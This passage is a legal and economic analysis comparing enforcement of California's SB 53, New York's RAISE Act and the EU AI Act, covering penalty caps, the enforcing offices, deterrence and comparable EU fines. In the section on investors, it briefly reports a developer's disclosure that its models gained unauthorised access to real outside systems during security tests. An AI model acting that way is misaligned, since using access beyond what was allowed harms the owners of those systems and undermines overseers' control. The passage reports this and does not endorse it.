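The UCL is again the most likely route, because the attorney general could argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice whatever the company's size. The rule that only the attorney general may sue covers the penalty "described in this section", so it does not obviously block claims under other laws. A small developer would reply that the legislature considered who should pay for violations and left small developers out. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome may depend on whether the attorney general seeks a penalty or only an order to publish the missing report.

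SB 53 protects employees of smaller developers against retaliation and lets them enforce that protection in court, but it does not thereby require their employers to file reports. It also overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so cities and counties cannot add such rules themselves.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the revenue test for the opposite reason. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. This is a fair criticism of the penalty section, because two companies could release equally dangerous models and hide the same kind of incident, yet only the one with higher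 revenue would face a penalty.

### The Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services, the state's public safety and emergency management agency (Morrison Foerster, 2025), receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal risks. It must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. From 1 January 2027, it must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

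Under SB 53, the Office cannot penalise a developer, sue one or order it to change anything. Its only real influence over the rules is the power to designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to California's, if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard, but if it does, failing to meet that standard counts as a violation of SB 53.

This separation avoids the AI Office's difficulty in advising companies it may later punish. A developer may be more open with an emergency agency than with the office that could sue it. But the attorney general needs evidence to bring a case, and SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to share any. The agency may send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies" after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It would also be the first to know if a company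 stopped sending its quarterly summaries, but the Act does not specify what it should do then.

Outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem, since incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. But the attorney general receives reports directly from employees, who may be the best source of evidence on whether a company follows its framework. An earlier version of the bill would also have required large developers to have annual independent audits of their compliance from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, but the September amendments removed this requirement.

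The attorney general was originally going to receive the incident reports as well. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the office still had that job in the version dated 2 September. According to the analysis, the Department of Justice estimated that its work under the bill would cost about $2 million a year, mostly for eight staff, and said it could not absorb the cost. Moving the reports elsewhere presumably reduced that cost, but the department kept responsibility for investigations and lawsuits.

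### How the cap fell from $10 million to $1 million

SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, its penalty clause left the amounts blank. Wiener agreed to add a scale of penalties based on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. In early September, a single limit replaced the scale. The table compares the two versions; "dangerous" means the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

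| Violation by a large developer | Limit in July 2025 | Limit in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The legislature cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million limit had applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. The legislature also raised the limit for lesser violations, by a factor of 100 in the mildest cases, and removed developers' chance to fix a first mistake without paying a penalty.

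The public record does not show who asked for the lower maximum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among several amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Winshell says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. These accounts are compatible, and Wiener had reason to compromise because the same governor had vetoed his previous bill.

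The three trade groups still objected to the lower cap, calling $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. They also thought a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. Their complaint about paperwork errors fits the final text better than the July version, which had a $10,000 limit and a period for correction. The final law leaves it to the attorney general and the courts to keep penalties low for minor mistakes.

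A better argument for a low cap is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do and keep promises they wrote themselves. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that many frontier developers already followed these practices. A modest penalty may be enough to make such companies keep their promises, especially if a public lawsuit would embarrass them. A very large penalty could also encourage them to promise less.

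However, Anthropic also warned in its letter that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If that pressure is strong, a company with a valuable model ready for release may decide more than once that a $1 million penalty is worth paying. The July scale had a higher limit for such a company. Under the final law, its second knowing and dangerous violation can draw a larger penalty than its first only if a judge set the first below the maximum.

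## How does New York divide enforcement between two offices?

New York copied California's list of punishable breaches almost word for word, but it set a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations and gave some of the oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services (DFS). The attorney general can sue a developer over any of those breaches. The DFS office registers large frontier developers, receives reports and writes rules. It can also impose a much smaller penalty, mainly for missing or false registrations.

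| Breach by a large frontier developer | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate document, misleading statement, unreported incident, or failure to follow its own framework | Attorney general, by suing | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| No disclosure statement, or false information in it | DFS office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
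| Unpaid share of the office's costs | DFS office, after notice and a hearing | An amount equal to the sum owed |

Each office can act without the other's permission. Voters elect the attorney general, while the DFS office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. A governor who wanted lighter enforcement could therefore restrain the DFS office but not the attorney general.

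### What the attorney general can sue over

Section 1427 of the RAISE Act, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), sets out the attorney general's powers. As in California's section 22757.15, one of the four grounds for a penalty is a developer's failure to comply with its own frontier AI framework. If a company promises outside testing in its framework and skips it, the attorney general can seek as large a penalty as for a missing report. The amount depends on the violation's severity, but the Act does not define severity.

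The higher limit for later violations addresses a weakness in California's law, which caps the penalty for a company's tenth violation at the same amount as for its first. However, the Act does not define a "subsequent" violation. For a developer that ignores its framework, hides the resulting incident and then publicly denies it, the maximum penalty would be $7 million in New York if the second and third violations count as subsequent, compared with $3 million in California.

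The developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found an earlier one, which would bring the total back to $3 million. The wording slightly favours the attorney general, because section 1427 does not mention an earlier judgment. But a court might see the higher cap as a punishment for companies that ignore a warning, and decide that a company that has never been to court has not been warned.

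Section 1427 also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. That argument would rarely defeat a penalty claim, since the violation is the developer's own failure to publish, report or keep a promise. But it might persuade a court that the violation was less severe.

### Registration and the daily penalty

According to the New York State Senate's text of the bill, a large frontier developer's disclosure statement must list the developer's business names, addresses and owners. It must also list three contacts, the first of whom must handle officials' inquiries.

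In its statement, a private developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded developer lists only owners with 50% or more, and many have no such owner. The statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially.

The statute lets the DFS office levy $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its statement or to correct false information. A developer that should have filed by 1 January 2027 but waited until 1 April could owe $90,000. The penalty would take 1,000 days to reach the $1 million that the attorney general can seek for a first violation.

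The rule for unpaid assessments is less clear. The office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the debt itself or a penalty of the same size on top of the debt. A developer that pays late would owe nothing extra under the first reading and twice the original amount under the second.

Both offices could act over the same missing registration. The Act requires a developer to send the disclosure statement, so failing to send it also seems to fit the attorney general's first ground. The daily penalty in section 1428 applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act. The attorney general could therefore seek up to $1 million while the daily penalty accumulates, so a developer that ignores the registration rule risks more than the daily penalty.

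The penalty clause in section 1428 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the phrase to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

### Reports and rules

As in California, the DFS office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from members of the public. Developers' reports to the DFS office are generally due within 72 hours.

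The Act directs the DFS office to consider passing these reports, and large developers' summaries of internal risks, to the attorney general. California's equivalent rule names its attorney general as a sender of reports but not as a recipient. It also requires officials to weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing anything, while in New York weighing those risks is optional. Evidence should therefore reach the attorney general more easily in New York than in California, although the DFS office can still decide not to share a report.

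From 1 January 2028, a year later than in California, the office must send the governor and leading legislators an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, along with any changes to the Act it recommends. The office must also publish a list of registered developers, which may tell outsiders more. If a company is known to have trained a frontier model and has enough revenue, anyone can check whether it is on the list.

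The office's most important power may be rulemaking. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the Act and consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as providing further information after an incident or sending the office frontier AI frameworks. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. That agency can only designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to the state's own, a power the DFS office also has.

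The RAISE Act sets no separate penalty for breaking a rule issued by the DFS office. But if a rule required a new report, the attorney general could argue that the report was a document required "under this article", and that a large developer that failed to send it owed up to $1 million. If that argument succeeded, the DFS office could widen what the attorney general can sue over without new legislation. A developer would reply that only the Act itself can create duties that carry penalties of that size.

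The office's rules can probably add paperwork but not safety standards. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had raised the possibility of safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down a model. The office would struggle to justify such a requirement as implementing a disclosure law, so the legislature would probably have to pass it.

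### Can the attorney general get an injunction?

Section 1427 provides only financial remedies. It does not let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release or make a developer publish its framework. Section 1428 bars unregistered companies from operating a frontier model in the state, but the only consequences it sets out are also financial.

The attorney general may be able to get an injunction under other laws, because the RAISE Act does not limit existing rights and remedies. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek a court order against repeated or persistent illegality in business. This might cover a developer that never published a framework, but probably not one that filed a single late report.

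The attorney general could also use the FAIR Business Practices Act, which Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, the day she first signed the RAISE Act. The FAIR Act extended the attorney general's consumer-protection powers to unfair and abusive practices, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*. The law firm expects considerable enforcement. A developer that advertises safety tests it does not run would be an obvious target, since its customers may have relied on the claim. It would be harder to show that a late report to the DFS office was unfair to consumers.

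A developer could object that the legislature chose financial penalties for these breaches, so the attorney general should not seek other remedies under a different statute. The clause preserving other remedies is a good answer to that objection, but a court might still decline to order a company to withdraw a model.

### How the governor and legislators agreed on lower caps

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) shows that the $10 million limit was still in the version Hochul signed that December.

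Hochul wanted a narrower law. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That would have matched California's cap, and she said publicly that she wanted a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states.

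Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed to scale back the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. She and legislators agreed that she would sign the original bill and they would pass her changes the following year. The law firm Davis Polk describes her approval as conditional on legislators passing those changes. The law therefore still had the old caps in early 2026, when lawyers were already advising clients to prepare for lower ones, as Loring (2026) did in *New York's RAISE Act*.

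The final caps are a tenth of those in the original bill. Hochul got her figure for a first violation, while the sponsors kept a limit three times as high for later violations. That looks like a compromise, although the 3-to-1 ratio may just have been carried over from the original bill.

Supporters of a stricter law lost both the higher penalty caps and the ban on deploying dangerous models in the amendments. The attorney general can therefore no longer seek a penalty for releasing such a model. A $10 million penalty for breaking that ban would have deterred companies differently from a $1 million penalty for breaking their own rules.

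In return, officials gained better access to information. The amendments created the DFS office and made large developers pay for it. The negotiated version also covers incidents involving big and small models, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). As in California, though, a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no penalty under the Act itself.

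### Preparations in late 2026

In early 2026, Hochul announced that the DFS office would oversee New York's laws on AI and digital technology generally, as well as the RAISE Act, as National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reported. She did not announce the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, until 21 September. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school and had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

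The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes. That gave large developers about seven weeks to register before the Act took effect. The Act has no grace period, so the daily penalty can apply from 1 January.

A week later, on 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will lead the attorney general's enforcement of the RAISE Act, provide technical expertise to the office's other investigators and develop policy proposals, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring when James announced it.

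Besides enforcing the RAISE Act, ASSET will work on consumer privacy, cybersecurity and digital scams, and help enforce laws on harmful intimate images and on how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that further protections for children who use chatbots begin in June 2027. These problems affect many New Yorkers directly and are likely to produce more complaints than an incomplete frontier AI framework, so the unit will have to decide how much time to reserve for the RAISE Act.

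In September, Attorney General James's office also urged AI company workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a promised test. But the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, does not protect them from retaliation, so they must rely on other laws or on anonymity.

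### Will a financial regulator be stricter?

The Department of Financial Services supervises New York's banks and insurers and has a reputation for strictness. If its new office treats AI developers the same way, enforcement could be firmer than the penalty caps suggest. The department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, presented the office as an extension of its financial services work, where it already has experience of balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

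Parts of the RAISE Act resemble financial supervision. Developers fund the office that oversees them, so it may be less exposed to budget cuts than an agency that depends on general taxes. The office can also require disclosure statements to include information beyond what the Act lists. It could use this power to ask detailed questions, and a developer that didn't answer them would risk the daily penalty.

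The department's links with other financial regulators could also be useful. Many of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before releasing it to the public, and the quarterly summaries are meant to reveal them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these confidential summaries through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York could then compare what a developer tells different states.

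Financial supervision may also affect AI developers through their customers. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator urged banks and insurers to keep up with cybersecurity threats, and cited the launch of powerful AI models as one development that can require new risk assessments. A bank that must reassess its risks will want information from the developers whose models it uses.

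But a bank supervisor's strictness depends on powers that the DFS office lacks. A supervisor can examine a bank's records, send staff to its premises and threaten its licence. The RAISE Act gives the office no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Registration is not a licence either, because the Act does not let the office reject a complete and accurate statement for poor safety practices or suspend a registration after a serious incident.

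The DFS office also cannot itself penalise the most serious breaches. If it finds that a developer has ignored its own framework or hidden an incident, it can only refer the matter to the attorney general, who may decide not to sue. For a missing disclosure statement, it can levy a modest penalty of at most $365,000 a year. A bank supervisor has stronger powers and can stop a bank that defies it from doing business.

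The department's record is therefore weak evidence that penalties will be high, but better evidence that New York will collect good information. An experienced regulator is more likely to notice a vague incident report, ask for an amended one and keep a record that a court can use. California's attorney general has no partner with the same supervisory experience or rulemaking power. Firmer enforcement depends mostly on ASSET, which must turn the DFS office's referrals into lawsuits while also policing chatbots, scams and privacy.

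## How heavy are the penalties for companies of this size?

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. In California and New York, the maximum depends only on the number of violations, so it is the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $100 billion.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
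| What raises the maximum | Higher turnover | More violations | More violations, especially after the first |
| What sets the amount below it | Nature, gravity and duration, with credit for commitments | Severity | Severity |
| Who decides | The Commission; the Court of Justice can change the amount | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues; the DFS office for registration penalties |
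| Orders available under the same law | Comply, reduce risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None for these breaches | None for these breaches |

### A developer with a turnover of 20 billion

The Commission could fine a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion up to 3% of that, or €600 million. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, California's attorney general would have to prove 600 violations and persuade the court to award the maximum for each one to reach the same amount.

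In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, so it would take 201 violations to reach $600 million. This assumes that every violation after the first is "subsequent", which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* leaves open. If that term requires an earlier court finding, reaching $600 million would take 600 violations in New York, as in California. If both states sued over the same conduct and New York's higher cap applied, 151 violations would be enough.

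The EU's €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is more than €15 million. California and New York also set their revenue test for large frontier developers at 500 million, but in dollars, so the €15 million figure is practically irrelevant to the companies their attorneys general can penalise under these laws.

### The same sum for OpenAI and Anthropic

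OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to an article on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). The figure comes from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. There is no public filing to check it against, because OpenAI submitted its share-listing documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially.

Anthropic's public filings show revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and another $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), for a total of $33.3 billion in nine months.

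| Turnover used | 3% of turnover | Violations needed in California | Violations needed in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 20 billion | 600 million | 600 | 201 |
| OpenAI, 2025: $13.07 billion | $392 million | 393 | 132 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026: $33.3 billion | $999 million | 999 | 334 |

The figures for the two real companies are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers only part of a year. The EU cap depends on turnover in "the preceding financial year", which most likely means the year before the Commission's decision. On that reading, a fine imposed on OpenAI in 2026 would be capped at $392 million.

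If Anthropic were fined in 2026, the EU cap would be much lower than the table suggests, because it would be based on 2025 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was only about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If its fourth-quarter revenue was between that of the quarters before and after, its 2025 total was between $4 billion and $7.3 billion, and the cap is between $120 million and $219 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, and the cap would be about $1.5 billion even if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing in the fourth quarter of that year.

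So when a developer is growing this fast, a slow investigation can multiply the maximum fine. The state caps would not change.

The maximum fine is harder to calculate for a developer that belongs to a larger group, as Google's AI business does. Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover and does not mention parent companies or affiliates. The Commission would probably count the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, so the cap would also be based on revenue from advertising and other businesses. A provider whose AI business is a small part of its group would have good reason to contest that.

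The maximum fine would hurt either company but would not threaten its survival. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a $999 million fine would use about 0.7% of it. OpenAI had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, so a $392 million fine would use less than 2% of it.

### When does a penalty deter?

In the standard economic model, a penalty deters a company if its probability multiplied by its size is greater than the gain from breaking the law. A $1 million penalty with a 10% chance of being imposed deters only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the company. The probability is the chance that the enforcer finds out about the breach, decides to act and wins.

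Consider again the developer tempted to skip an outside test that its framework promises. Suppose the test takes two weeks, and the company has Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averages about $185 million a day, and expects the new model to raise revenue by 10%. Delaying the release by two weeks would then cost it about $259 million in sales.

Profit is a better measure of what the company gains. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 15%, which would reduce the gain to about $39 million. The gain may be higher, because the company has already paid for much of the work on the new model and because a rival might take its customers during the delay. It may be lower if customers wait for the new model.

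If the skipped test counts as one violation, neither state's penalty is nearly large enough to make the company wait two weeks, even if the penalty were certain to be imposed. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million, the amount of the penalty, about every eight minutes.

At the EU's maximum fine of $999 million, the company should wait if it puts the chance of that fine above 4%, counting only profit as gain, or above 26%, counting all $259 million in sales. But a fine at the maximum is unlikely. If the company expected a fine of $200 million, the chance would have to be above 19% counting only profit. Counting all sales, no probability would be high enough, because the fine would be smaller than the gain.

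A missed report is different because the company usually gains little from it. If preparing a report costs $50,000 in staff time, a $1 million penalty deters the company once the chance of paying it exceeds 5%. Courts would probably impose less for a single late document, and a $100,000 penalty would deter the company only if the chance of paying it exceeded 50%.

The state caps may still be enough to make companies publish required documents, since anyone can see that a company has released a model without a transparency report. But incident reports are confidential, and the company may be the only one that knows about an incident. It may also gain far more than staff time by not reporting, if the report would reveal a failure that could drive away a large customer. The caps are therefore reasonably suited to deterring carelessness about paperwork but poorly suited to deterring concealment.

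### How counting changes the result

All these results depend on what counts as one violation. If a court treated each day that the untested model was available during those two weeks as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $14 million in California and $40 million in New York. New York's penalty would just exceed the $39 million gain based on profit, but only if the company was certain to pay the full amount. If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty, it would take 27 violations in New York or 78 in California for the expected penalty to at least match that gain.

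| How a court might count | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken promise | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of five untested models | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each day for two weeks | 14 | $14 million | $40 million |
| Each day for 90 days | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

Counting violations by user or conversation could produce totals in the billions, but it is hard to imagine a court accepting that for a single skipped test. Daily counting is more plausible but also uncertain. New York's legislators wrote an explicit daily penalty for missing registrations, and a developer could argue that they would have done the same for other breaches if they had wanted daily penalties there too. A statute with a much lower cap per violation can sometimes cost a defendant more. The UCL's limit is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations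 would equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The number of infringements matters less for the EU cap, but it may affect the fine. When the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, it set separate amounts for three breaches, including €45 million for misleading verification checkmarks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Article 101 does not make clear whether several infringements share one 3% limit. The Commission could also try to adopt separate decisions, as it did when it fined Google twice on the same day in July 2026.

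### What the Commission has actually fined large technology firms

A high penalty cap may deter companies no better than a lower one if the enforcer never approaches it. No court has yet set a penalty for a frontier developer under either state law, and the Commission's powers over GPAI providers are only four months old. The best evidence on how the Commission uses such powers comes from two other EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates how the largest technology companies treat competitors and customers.

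The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and the DMA caps them at 10% (TechCentral.ie, *Apple, Meta hit with combined €700m in fines*, 2025). The last column below gives the turnover at which each fine would have been the maximum.

| Company | Law | Fine | Cap | Turnover at which the fine equals the cap |
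|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | DSA | €120 million | 6% | €2 billion |
| Temu | DSA | €200 million | 6% | €3.3 billion |
| Meta | DMA | €200 million | 10% | €2 billion |
| Apple | DMA | €500 million | 10% | €5 billion |
| Google (search) | DMA | €460 million | 10% | €4.6 billion |
| Google (app store) | DMA | €430 million | 10% | €4.3 billion |

Apple, Meta and Google each have annual revenue well above €100 billion, so their fines were less than 1% of turnover, against a cap of 10%. X is far smaller, and its fine may have been much closer to its limit. The Apple and Meta amounts come from *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025), and the Google amounts come from *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026).

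If the Commission treated AI developers as it treated those three, a company with a turnover of 20 billion might pay less than 60 million instead of 600 million. The EU's apparent advantage would then be much smaller, though California would still need up to 60 violations to reach the same amount.

However, the fines did not shrink in proportion to company size. X paid more than half as much as Meta, though it is a small fraction of Meta's size, and the Commission said that X's turnover played no direct role in the calculation. A frontier developer might therefore face a fine of one or two hundred million euros even if its revenue is small compared with Apple's or Google's. In 2026, a fine of 200 million euros would be about half the maximum for OpenAI and might exceed the maximum for Anthropic.

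The Temu case is the closest parallel to the frontier AI duties because it was about a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the online retailer relied on general information about its industry, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly examine how its own recommendations might spread them. An independent organisation bought and tested products from the site for the Commission, and many of the chargers and baby toys failed. The Commission called the failure to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement".

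A frontier developer could make similar mistakes, for example by relying on general claims about AI risk or by testing a model without the tools customers will connect to it. The Commission would then do its own tests, as it did with Temu's toys. It could fine the developer for a poor assessment even if no one had been hurt. Under the state laws, a poor assessment is not a violation in itself.

The Commission can also take years to impose a fine. It fined Temu 19 months after opening proceedings and Google 28 months after opening its investigations. It opened its case against Meta over the DSA in April 2024 and had only reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements by December 2026. At the pace of the Temu and Google cases, an AI Act case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine between August 2028 and May 2029, when the model would probably be obsolete. Fines are also infrequent.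 Temu's was only the second under the DSA (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *EU fines Temu €200M over unsafe toys, non-compliant products*).

### Do fines of this size change what companies do?

*Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the digital rights group EDRi, questions whether the "low fines" on Apple and Meta will change the companies' behaviour. Google's record gives some support to that doubt. Its EU competition penalties total €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, according to Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act*. About €9.5 billion of that came before the 2026 fines, though the earlier penalties were for different conduct under different rules.

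The other evidence is more encouraging. Temu had until the end of August 2026 to submit a plan to fix its risk assessments, and the EU backed the plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Google had begun testing changes to its search results before the Commission fined it, and had already changed some of its app store terms. The Commission called this progress towards compliance but not yet full compliance.

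The fines may not have been Google's only reason to comply. It had 60 days to comply with the July decisions or risk periodic payments of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, which could have been many times larger than the fines. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission impose such payments on GPAI providers. The Commission can order a provider to comply and then fine it again, up to the same 3% limit, for ignoring the order. That is a weaker threat, especially if the second fine also takes two years.

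### Reputation, investors and withdrawal

The deterrence condition includes only the penalty, but a company may lose more from the publicity. According to media reports cited by Nolan, Anthropic is targeting a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for its share listing. A 0.1% fall in that valuation would cost shareholders $1.5 billion to $2 billion, more than the $999 million EU fine in the earlier example and over a thousand times the California maximum for one violation. A lawsuit that ended in a $1 million penalty could therefore cost shareholders far more than the penalty itself if investors took it as a sign of wider problems.

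Investors who already know about a company's other failures may not care much about an incomplete framework. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. The company was nevertheless seeking one of the highest valuations of any new listing.

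Unhappy shareholders would also have limited power over Anthropic. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board. Investors could sell their shares but could not vote the management out over a safety scandal. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, so its directors could reasonably decide to obey a safety rule even if breaking it would be more profitable.

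Customers and employees may influence a company's conduct more than penalties do. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them could cost more than the EU fine in the example. The company also warned investors that employees might leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its safety values. An attorney general's claim that it had broken its own framework could prompt them to leave, whatever the penalty. Reputation is a less reliable restraint on a company whose customers and staff did not choose it for safety, and a breach that stays secret does not damage a company's reputation.

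An order to withdraw a model could cost far more than a fine. Suppose again that a developer takes in $185 million a day, a fifth of it from the EU. Losing all of that EU income would cost the developer $37 million a day and would exceed $999 million after 27 days. It would lose less if customers could switch to its older models, and more if they moved to a competitor and stayed there, since the losses would then continue after the order ended.

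A fine also comes years after a release, when the company has already earned the money, whereas an order to restrict a model can cut off the gain while the company is still earning it. In the earlier example, the developer would have no reason to skip a two-week test to launch sooner if it expected the Commission to take the model off the market for a month.

The Commission would find it hard to use such an order often, because it would disrupt European businesses that had built products on the model and would be difficult to justify for a late report or a missing paragraph. For those breaches, a fine is still the realistic penalty in the EU.

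## Can private people or companies enforce these duties?

A private right of action lets a person or company sue over a violation without waiting for the government. None of the three laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, gives outsiders this right, although other EU laws provide some ways to bring a case to court.

Under the penalty section of California's law, a penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". This restricts who can collect a penalty. New York's disclaimer is broader because it covers every kind of claim under the RAISE Act, providing that nothing in the Act creates a "private right of action" for violations. A lawyer looking for another way to enforce the duties therefore has more room in California.

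### Why legislators left it out

The main argument for private suits is that enforcement then doesn't depend on one office. An attorney general may lack staff, have other priorities or be beholden to the industry. Two state laws on biometric data, such as face scans, show the difference. Illinois passed its law in 2008 and let individuals sue, and a class action begun in 2015 led Facebook to pay $650 million. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, and no attorney general used it until 2022.

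Texas then settled with Meta, Facebook's parent company, for $1.4 billion, more than twice what the private plaintiffs had won. Public enforcement can therefore bring larger payouts than private lawsuits, but in Texas it took 13 years to start, which is a very long time in the life of a frontier model.

Illinois also provides the best evidence against allowing private suits. In 2023 its Supreme Court held that a company could violate the law each time it scanned a worker's fingerprint. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The next year, legislators amended the law to limit each person to one recovery. Companies facing claims of that size may settle even weak cases, and the lawyers may gain more than the people they represent.

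Courts may also put companies under opposing pressures. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September 2026 for publicly agreeing to slow AI development. The users argue that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two months later, other plaintiffs asked a court to make the same four companies, and Meta, stop. The two suits do not strictly conflict, because a company could obey such an order without making an agreement with its rivals, but neither court has the job of deciding how fast AI should advance.

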